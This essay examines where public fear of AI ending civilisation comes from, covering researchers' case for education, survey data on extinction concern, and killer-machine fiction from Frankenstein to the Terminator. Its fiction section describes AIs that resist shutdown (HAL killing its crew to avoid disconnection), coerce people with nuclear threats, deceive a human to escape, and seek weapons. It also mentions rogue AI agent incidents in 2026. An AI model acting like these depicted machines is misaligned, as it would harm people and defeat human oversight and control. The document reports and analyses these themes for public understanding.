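# Public fear that AI will destroy civilisation: where it comes from, and whether education about AI's capabilities can answer it

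## The question asked at AI talks and the argument for answering it with education

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer technology that does things people normally need intelligence for, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. When researchers explain AI to the public, people often ask whether it will end human civilisation. Many of these researchers trace the question to films about killer robots, above all *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. They recommend education, because they think people who knew what AI can and cannot do would worry less, or would worry about other things. Other researchers, including some pioneers of the field, think the danger is real. If they are right, learning more about AI might well make the public more worried.

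### How audiences put the question

In March 2011 four school pupils used the British website I'm a Scientist to ask researchers whether their robots ever rebel and take over the world. Most of the replies in *do your robots ever rebel and take over the world?* (Winfield, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) were jokes, but Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, answered seriously. Winfield wrote that people design robots, so only an evil genius would build one that could rebel, but also worried that a powerful robot might do something wrong by accident and get out of hand.

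Four years later an anonymous teacher of AI put a version of the problem to the physicist Stephen Hawking, in an exchange reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). The teacher's classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation". Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, hears about *The Terminator* at parties, according to the programme notes for the BBC's *The Life Scientific*. He recorded an episode before an audience at London's Royal Institution, and the first topic in the BBC's article on the event, *Artificial Intelligence*, was whether our fear of AI is justified. In March 2026 a woman in Florida asked the blogger Philip Greenspun to reassure her that AI would not kill everyone. She explained that she had seen the movies about Skynet, so she knew what could happen. Greenspun (2026) admits in *What do we tell the AI fearful* that the reassurance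 did not go well.

Anecdotes like these show that people ask the question, but not how many people are afraid. They are also weaker evidence about the influence of films than they seem. The woman in Florida named the films herself, but the pupils of 2011 named none. In the classroom, the teacher brought up the Terminator, while the students who argued back had been reading press reports of warnings by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

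Organisers also invite the question. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave a talk at the Hasso-Plattner-Institut in 2017 titled *Will AI end jobs, wars, or humanity?* The publicity for his later festival appearance, UNSW's *The end of the world (as we know it)*, promised "maybe, the end of us". In *Will AI destroy the human race?*, Lane recalls a London debate whose hosts wanted two speakers to argue that humanity was doomed, two to argue that AI was completely safe, and nobody in between. More recently, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Annual Public Policy Lecture* (2026), held in Cambridge on 26 November, was advertised as "We're all going to die! (Or are we?)".

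### What the words mean

There is no generally accepted definition of AI. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, collected dozens of definitions for its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, and settled on the British government's, which covers technologies that can perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence.

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program improves by working through data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The dominant kind of program is the neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes. Each node weights the signals it receives, and training adjusts those weights until similar inputs produce consistent outputs. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) explains that ChatGPT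 works this way. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

The Lords committee also distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence, which would match the full range of human intellect. In 2018 it saw "little to no progress" towards the general kind. Language models are hard to place in either category, since a single one can write an essay, fix a program and suggest something for dinner.

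Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regards it as a grave danger, gave a similar definition in a debate in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*. He added that no such AI exists yet, though companies say they are racing to build it.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives an example in its *AI FAQ* (2015). A system ordered to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs could do so by closing every bridge from five to ten in the morning. That would meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose, which was to help people get around.

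Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. The definition does not require the AI to have a robot body, be conscious or hate people. Hawking told the anonymous teacher that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He compared the AI to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who bears ants no ill will but will drown them if their anthill is in the valley to be flooded.

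### The education argument in four premises

According to the education argument, fear that AI will end civilisation comes largely from popular images, and teaching people what AI can and cannot do should address it. The argument has four parts, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **The fear is widespread.** Opinion surveys can test this, provided one watches the wording. A prompted question names AI as a possible cause of extinction. An unprompted one leaves respondents to think of AI themselves, and the two need not give the same picture.
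2. **It comes mainly from popular images of robots and AI killing people.** The best test is an experiment in which some people see such images, others do not, and researchers compare their beliefs afterwards. It also helps to ask worried people for their reasons, and to check whether worry rose when films came out or when scientists issued warnings.
3. **An accurate account of AI's abilities would show the fear to be misplaced or exaggerated.** No survey bears on this, because it is a claim about AI. The evidence is what AI systems do, how quickly they improve, and how good the arguments are about systems nobody has built yet.
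4. **Teaching that account would change people's minds.** Here one wants people's views before and after a lesson, with a comparison group that had no lesson. Finding that computer scientists are calmer than other people would not be enough, since people who like a technology are more likely to study it. Scholars of science communication call the assumption at work the deficit model: the public worries about a technology because it lacks knowledge, so information will reduce the worry.

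Each premise can be false independently of the others. Someone who got the fear from a film might still be right, because a bad source does not make a belief false. The fear might also be groundless and still persist however many lectures people attend.

The phrase "what AI can and cannot do" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to today's systems or future ones. The people who warn of extinction are mostly talking about future systems. When another questioner asked Hawking whether the warnings concerned current developments or the distant future, he said the distant future. An accurate account of today's AI therefore answers that worry only if it is combined with a claim about how far off dangerous AI is.

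### The complaints of the 2010s

AI researchers began making the argument in earnest around 2014. In June of that year, Matthew Howard, a lecturer at King's College London, wrote that Hollywood and "alarmist or poorly informed media claims" drove much of the public's perception of robots. His post, *#AskRobotics* (Howard, 2014), began with the sort of questions people ask, from whether machines will threaten the human race to whether they can do the washing up.

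In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, signed by Hawking and Musk among others, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Newspapers turned it into a warning of doom. Within weeks Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity is "purely science fiction", and that fear should not steer research (Littman, 2015).

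Littman argued that the story of doom needs an "intelligence explosion", in which programs as clever as people improve themselves faster and faster, and gave reasons to doubt that this would happen. Faster computers need factories and money as well as ingenuity, Littman wrote, and physics limits how quickly a transistor can switch. Littman also objected that many problems we associate with intelligence belong to a mathematical class called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a fast general method. (Littman's example, factoring large numbers, is not known to belong to it.) This last objection is weaker than it seems, because Littman grants that people don't solve such problems exactly either but rely on rough mental models of the world, and the essay doesn't rule out a machine with better rough models.

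In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* collected similar opinions from people who worked in the field. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called human-level AI a difficult goal, if not a hopeless one. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said that people in the field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public and might put off investors and students, and he feared that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers. Bengio has since changed his mind and now warns of the danger himself. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI firm Vicarious, concluded that researchers have "an obligation to educate the public about the difference between Hollywood and reality".

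The magazine's writer described the field's most urgent task as a "branding challenge". The phrase is revealing because researchers who depend on investors and students benefit from a calm public. That is a reason to look at their arguments and not just their standing, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

Others soon joined in:

- Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, expected mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks rather than machines running amok, as reported by Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*. Dietterich nonetheless welcomed the $10 million that Musk had just given for safety research.
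- Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.
- Littman and eighteen colleagues listed the biggest myths about robots for Business Insider, an effort "to set the record straight", in the words of Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Interviewed By Business Insider About Robot Myths*.

Much of this reassurance relied on the claim that worrying AI was far off. George said the field was "a long way away" from anything that should concern the public. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Littman told a questioner that machines as smart as humans would probably arrive eventually but were very far off. Such a claim can be reasonable when made but out of date ten years later, so a lecturer who repeats it has to check that it still holds.

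Winfield also had a grievance against newspapers. In 2009 a journalist rang to ask about a scientific meeting on robot ethics. The two agreed it was a dull story about scientists behaving responsibly, but that Sunday it ran as "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent days on the radio denying it. By 2017 Winfield's position had hardened. In the opening statement to a British Academy debate, published by Robohub as *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield called an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" and asked for attention to the unintelligent AIs that decide people's loan applications.

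Wooldridge's motive is similar. After waiting a couple of years for someone else to correct the press, Wooldridge wrote a popular book, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), with a section called "The Terminator Is BS". Wooldridge told Allsopp (2020), in *TechWeek*, that there are plenty of things to worry about, "just not the Hollywood things", then discussed data privacy, weapons and software that watches workers' keystrokes. Five years later, Wooldridge complained that talk of takeover "tends to suck all the oxygen out of the room", as quoted by Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*. In the same interview, Wooldridge suggested that the story is at least as old as *Frankenstein* and grips people because it is a parent's nightmare, in which the child turns on you. If so, *The Terminator* may owe its success to a fear that people already had.

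The Lords committee judged many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes that line with some annoyance and cites Hawking in reply. When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, one peer said films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series were partly responsible for public mistrust. The peer also blamed Xi Jinping's and Vladimir Putin's real-world ambitions for AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

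The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) also blamed stories, but it recommended more varied stories rather than lessons, pointing out that Japanese audiences grew up with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat. A companion report, *AI narratives workshop findings*, says that narratives can leave false perceptions that are "hard to overturn", which is a problem for anyone who relies on teaching.

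### Agreement about the Terminator

The people who warned of extinction also complained about the Terminator films. The Future of Life Institute called its concern "very different from the Terminator-like scenarios" in the press, and thought a superintelligent system with a harmless-sounding but badly specified goal was much more likely. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes the risk seriously, has said that science fiction damaged the case by making it sound ridiculous. The online writer skluug, who quotes Piper, shares the worry but dislikes the disclaimer, and would say that something like the film could happen, though without the time travel.

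A lecturer can therefore refute the film completely without answering the other worry. The anonymous teacher came close to seeing this when telling students that software has no motives or evil morality and is "merely (ruthlessly) trying to optimize a function" that people wrote. The teacher meant this to contrast with the popular picture of dangerous AI, but Hawking's argument starts from the same point, in nearly the same words.

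### What the AI100 panel recommended

In September 2021, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the fullest statement of what AI researchers should tell the public. AI100 is a project based at Stanford University that publishes a panel report every five years, most recently in 2026. Littman was the first-named of the 2021 report's seventeen authors, and Walsh was another. The report's chapter on public opinion, *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, is milder than Littman's 2015 essay.

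The panel thought the problem was already shrinking because public understanding had become more nuanced and was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears". It said that many people were coming to worry more about discrimination, inequality and lost jobs, and that surveillance and disinformation were also widely discussed. The panel cited no survey showing this shift, only polls on how positive people feel about AI in general. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the panel's report, and Wooldridge has described the debate that followed as reaching "slightly hysterical levels".

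The panel complained that press coverage "often distorts and exaggerates" AI's potential for both good and harm, but credited the press with alerting people to real problems such as bias. The panel also found that people were better informed about future breakthroughs in medicine and transport than about the AI they already used in spam filters, web search and translation.

The panel criticised its own profession, saying that AI researchers "have not been as engaged publicly as they need to be". When researchers did speak, they dwelt on new methods and progress towards general intelligence instead of giving people a realistic sense of AI's limits and risks. The panel held up climate scientists as the example to follow, because they had once been reluctant to talk to outsiders but had learned to do it. It wanted AI researchers to help people tell different kinds of AI apart and to stop presenting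 each advance as the one that changes everything.

Two of their recommendations fit poorly with the idea that education can cure fear. They wrote that educators should not pretend that there is a "single objective, disinterested, and neutral view of AI to present". They also wrote that, "most importantly", the field should move beyond educating or talking to the public, towards conversation in which the public takes part. A lecturer who follows that advice has to be ready for people to argue back and to still be worried after listening.

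### A weak version and a strong one

The argument for education therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that education about AI should address the question of extinction because people deserve a considered answer, and it assumes little more than that people keep asking. The strong version is that education will dispel the fear. It depends on all four premises, and George's remark about Hollywood and reality only makes sense if most of them hold.

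Some speakers already follow the weak version without attempting the strong one. *Human-led AI*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, used the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, to explain why it is hard to give a machine the right goal. The lecturer called this an unsolved scientific problem that worries sensible people. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, the speaker explained the intelligence explosion, asked "So are we doomed?", and answered, "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe." The speaker's gut feeling was that the chance of extinction was at least 10%. At a talk to a large crowd at the University of Toronto, someone asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose team showed the power of many-layered neural networks in the 2000s, what students entering the field should do. Hinton told them to work on AI safety.

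## How many people fear that AI will end humanity

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than four months earlier, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and that 6% counted AI among their top two issues. Pollsters have asked about several different things, so no single percentage can establish whether the fear is widespread, which is the first premise of the education argument.

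### Polls that name AI

Nearly all the headline figures come from prompted questions. The table below shows four American polls from 2026. The Politico poll is described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and YouGov's spring survey is in its *AI* (2026). The wording of Quinnipiac's question comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of polls for the website Our World in Data.

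| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | 63% (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
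| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? (paraphrase) | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? (shortened) | 45% (18% very, 27% somewhat) |

An older poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), put the figure at 53% among 1,770 adults in October 2025.

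Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone can still be concerned that it "could potentially threaten" survival. YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate, and people who put the chance at one in twenty might well choose that word. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%, much closer to Jain's.

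YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% took it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split the same way as the rest, its figure would have been about 54%. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, since Quinnipiac and Politico polled people after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents.

The polls also differ in who answers them. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while YouGov questions an opt-in panel of people who have signed up, then weights their answers to match the population. Roser leaves opt-in polls out of the comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. That is a good reason to distrust small percentages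 from opt-in panels, but opt-in sampling can't account for the 73%, which came from random dialling.

People who fear for human survival may be worried about humans misusing AI rather than a machine uprising, so a lecturer who assumes they fear an uprising will often be wrong. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

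The public also distrusts the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. But in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### YouGov's test of its own question

In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The result drew comment on social media and in the press, partly because YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

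YouGov therefore ran a second survey that month, with 1,000 people and different questions leading up to the one about concern. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. It began with human extinction in general, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. People could also answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did, and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were. The result was again 46%.

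So the figure did not depend on the lead-up. However, respondents in both surveys were asked how "concerned" they were, and the second survey suggests that people say they are concerned rather easily. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war. AI ranked fifth, behind these two, a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

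When YouGov named no cause, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it, even though the broader concern should include the narrower one. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to raise concern.

Naming AI as the cause may make little difference to how many people fear human extinction. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, four percentage points fewer than were concerned about AI doing so a month later.

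Adding a deadline makes a bigger difference. In YouGov's second survey of 2023, which set no deadline, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in the same month but asked about fixed periods. It estimated that 22% of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two pollsters used slightly different scales, so the comparison is rough, but some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future.

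How a pollster describes AI may also affect the answers. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found only 9%. Monmouth offered fewer answer options, but it also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Rethink Priorities pointed out that this description may have led people to imagine something hostile.

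### When nobody mentions AI

The longest series of surveys that ask about human extinction without mentioning AI comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the risk. It asks Americans to list three events, most probable first, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but someone who lists only "technology" doesn't.

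The share of respondents who qualified rose from 7% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared, to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% by August 2026.

The Observatory surveys 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With a sample of that size, chance can move a result near 34% by about five points in either direction. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't, and chance cannot explain a rise from 7% to 34%.

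Besides chance, the choice of sample could add error, because people who answer online surveys for money may well hear more about AI than other people do. The post's author adds that some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and doubts that the 34% means much by itself. The trend is more trustworthy than the level, provided the people on Prolific have not changed much since 2022.

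The series measures whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction, so "aware" is also a generous label. Because "robots" is a valid answer, someone who has only seen *The Terminator* scores the same as someone who has read Hawking. Someone who lists robots third, after nuclear war and a pandemic, may consider the danger remote. Someone who knows the argument about superintelligence well and rejects it will probably leave AI out and count as unaware.

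In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a very similar question. This sample was nearly five times as large, and the researchers weighted it by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. They estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

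A year earlier, YouGov had let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose robots or AI. That was a larger share than wrote down AI when Rethink Priorities asked without a list. The share choosing climate change was smaller, at 38%, perhaps because YouGov's respondents mostly chose two causes while those of Rethink Priorities mostly wrote down three. Choosing fewer causes should have lowered the figure for AI too, which makes its higher figure more notable.

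Rethink Priorities has two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find the threat plausible once someone else mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of Americans included a rough test of whether people hide their views about extinction by AI. People who hide an opinion may still attribute it to others, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of the population thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. The difference could mean that a few people were hiding their views, but respondents may just have guessed badly.

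Americans respond much as the British do when asked to choose from a list. When YouGov asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 16% picked robots or AI and 55% picked nuclear war. Only 2% picked an alien invasion, although two years earlier a quarter had said they were "concerned" about one. This suggests that much of the concern in such polls disappears when people have to choose.

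### Whether the fear has grown, and among whom

Concern on YouGov's wording was 46% in the spring of 2023 and 45% in the spring of 2026, with a dip in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 American adults in late 2024 that found 36%. From April 2023 to December 2025, the share of the Observatory's respondents who named AI unprompted doubled. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but more people seem to have come to think of the danger unprompted, while the share who found it worrying when asked stayed about the same.

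According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Other polls from the same month show a similar divide. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

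None of these polls shows why liberals changed their views and conservatives didn't. It may be because President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction. If so, party loyalty now affects people's answers, and a lesson about how AI works would have to compete with it. Still, the fear isn't confined to one side, since a majority of Trump's voters told Politico's pollsters that the risk was at least moderate.

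The gap between the parties can reverse when people have to choose among causes. When YouGov let people pick up to three from a list in August 2025, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. This may be because more Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, which 56% of them picked, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suspects something similar in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change.

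Fear that AI will end humanity now depends less on age. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. YouGov had only 282 people in the younger group and 209 in the older, so the figures are imprecise, but the change is too large to put down to chance. But McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young people's concern about AI in general has kept rising and that they worry about losing jobs.

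Men and women were about equally concerned in YouGov's spring survey, at 45% and 46%. Similar shares of each ethnic group were concerned, but 27% of Hispanic and 25% of Black respondents were very concerned, compared with 14% of white respondents. In a study of all kinds of concern about AI by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, demographics accounted for only 8% of the differences between people.

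There is less evidence from other countries. In the Observatory's early surveys, 11% of Dutch respondents named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 7% of Americans. Britain's 9% falls between the two, although the British survey came later. Worry about AI's impact was rising in Britain too by September 2026, when YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings.

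### What "concerned" can mean

A person can be concerned about extinction because it seems likely, because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely, or because the thought of it causes anxiety. Rethink Priorities made this point about YouGov's question in 2023 and tried to separate these meanings of "concerned".

To measure anxiety, the survey asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every negative effect of AI, so the share who worried a lot about extinction must have been smaller still. The survey is more than three years old, and it did not compare worry about AI with other worries, such as money or health. But it shows that nearly half the population can be "concerned" in one poll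 while few people in another worry much from day to day.

More recent data show a similar pattern. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs. Many people worry about extinction, but most of them mildly, and they worry more about other effects of AI.

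An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so half of respondents gave at least that figure. People who accept a 15% chance of extinction and say they are "somewhat concerned" are, if anything, understating how serious it is.

Few of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely also treated AI as a priority. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without putting AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly did not think extinction likely, and were probably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

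Jain's title goes too far in describing the 25% as people who "don't care". A voter with only two places to fill may rank the cost of living above AI because the rent is due this month, or may doubt that any politician could do much about AI. People seem to care a good deal when pollsters ask them about a particular policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted development paused to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue.

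The first premise is therefore true in the sense that a large part of the public, at least in the United States, regards extinction by AI as a real possibility, but it is doubtful that many people live in dread of it. A lecturer can expect someone to ask about extinction without assuming that the person is frightened.

This may not last. Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly, as it did when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected the right to abortion. Jain's poll ended on 3 June 2026, before most of that summer's incidents, so the 6% may already be out of date.

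## Stories of machines that kill their makers, from Frankenstein to The Terminator

The second premise of the education argument is that people get their fear of AI from popular images of killer robots. Experiments can test whether such images change people's beliefs, but this section first describes what the stories contain. In killer-robot stories, machines turn on their makers and kill or rule them. Writers told such stories long before anyone built a computer, and some early ones are closer to what AI researchers worry about than *The Terminator* is.

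### From Frankenstein to Skynet

In Greek legend, a bronze giant called Talos guarded Crete by throwing stones at pirates. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls Talos the first killer robot, but he was doing the job he was given. The classic story of a creation that turns on its maker is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818).

Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life, is horrified and runs away. The creature starts out gentle and becomes violent only after Frankenstein and everyone else reject it. According to an essay published by Aberystwyth University, the film versions left this out and made the creature evil from the start. The films also left out an argument about extinction. The creature asks for a mate, and Frankenstein half builds one, then tears her apart because he has no idea what she would be like and fears that the pair's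 descendants might threaten "the very existence of the species of man". He decides he has no right to take that risk for everyone else.

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would evolve until they replaced humans as the dominant form of life. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, which he signed Cellarius. Butler's machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". They gain power because people find them useful and spend more and more of their lives looking after them. Eventually the machines keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and treat us kindly because they need us to feed and repair them.

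Butler saw that this protection would end if machines learned to reproduce without help. He called for "war to the death" against every machine, and said that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun. He was at least half joking, as in the same letter he looked forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". But in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control.

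The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word, which is related to *robota*, meaning forced labour. The earliest known use of "robot" is on the title page of the play's 1920 first edition, according to the Internet Archive (2021). The play's robots are biological machines rather than metal ones, as Čapek insisted in a letter described in Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021).

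In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a factory sells robots as cheap labour until they revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker. Killing the others was a mistake, because the formula for making robots is lost and only the company's physicist could have recovered it. The play added mass production and the extermination of the human race to the story of machines that kill their makers. Čapek didn't think the play was really about technology, though. When London critics made what he thought was too much of the robots, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

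The American writer Isaac Asimov complained that magazine fiction kept repeating a single story about robots, in which they "were created and destroyed their creator". According to the *Frankenstein Monster* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in a March 1947 story for what he elsewhere called "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The encyclopedia describes his complaint as a little disingenuous, since Eando Binder and others had written about friendly robots before him.

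Asimov answered the fear by arguing that robots would have safety features, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. His fictional robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The analogy works only if engineers know how to build the safety feature, as they do with a hilt. Asimov seems to have seen this. In the sentence that introduced the term "Frankenstein complex", quoted in Wiktionary's entry for it, a character concedes that the complex "has a certain justification", and that this is why the First Law exists.

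In the same year, Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands", about robots built to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots are dangerous because they obey this rule perfectly. They forbid anything that might cause an injury, and they alter the brains of people who are unhappy about it.

Film took over the story in the late 1960s:

- In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL runs a spaceship. When HAL learns that the crew may disconnect it, it decides that they are endangering the mission and kills most of them.
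- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about an American defence computer designed to prevent war. It joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and prevents war by threatening to fire nuclear missiles at anyone who disobeys.
- *The Terminator* (1984) supplied the picture that newspapers still use, a metal skeleton with red eyes that cannot be reasoned with. Skynet, the network that sends it, has already started a nuclear war and is hunting the survivors.
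- In *The Matrix* (1999) the machines have won. They farm human bodies for electricity and keep the minds busy with a simulated world, so almost nobody knows.
- In *Ex Machina* (2014) a robot called Ava charms a young programmer into helping her escape, then leaves him locked in.
- The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) is the Entity, a program that spreads through computer networks, fakes what people see and hear, and goes after the world's nuclear weapons.

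### The hopes that come with the fears

Killer robots are only one part of what people have imagined about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four hopes, each paired with a corresponding fear.

| Hope | Fear | How one leads to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps us alive and healthy | Inhumanity | People extend their lives until they are more machine than human |
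| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence | People who need not work find that nobody needs them |
| Gratification: AI meets every desire | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising | The power turns on the people who built it |

Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on control. A weapon can give its owners dominance, but if they lose control of it, the result is an uprising. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argued that the hopes and fears have the same source. A machine would need humanlike qualities to do everything we want, and those qualities would also let it refuse. This explains *R.U.R.* well but "With Folded Hands" less well, since Williamson's robots never refuse anything their rule requires.

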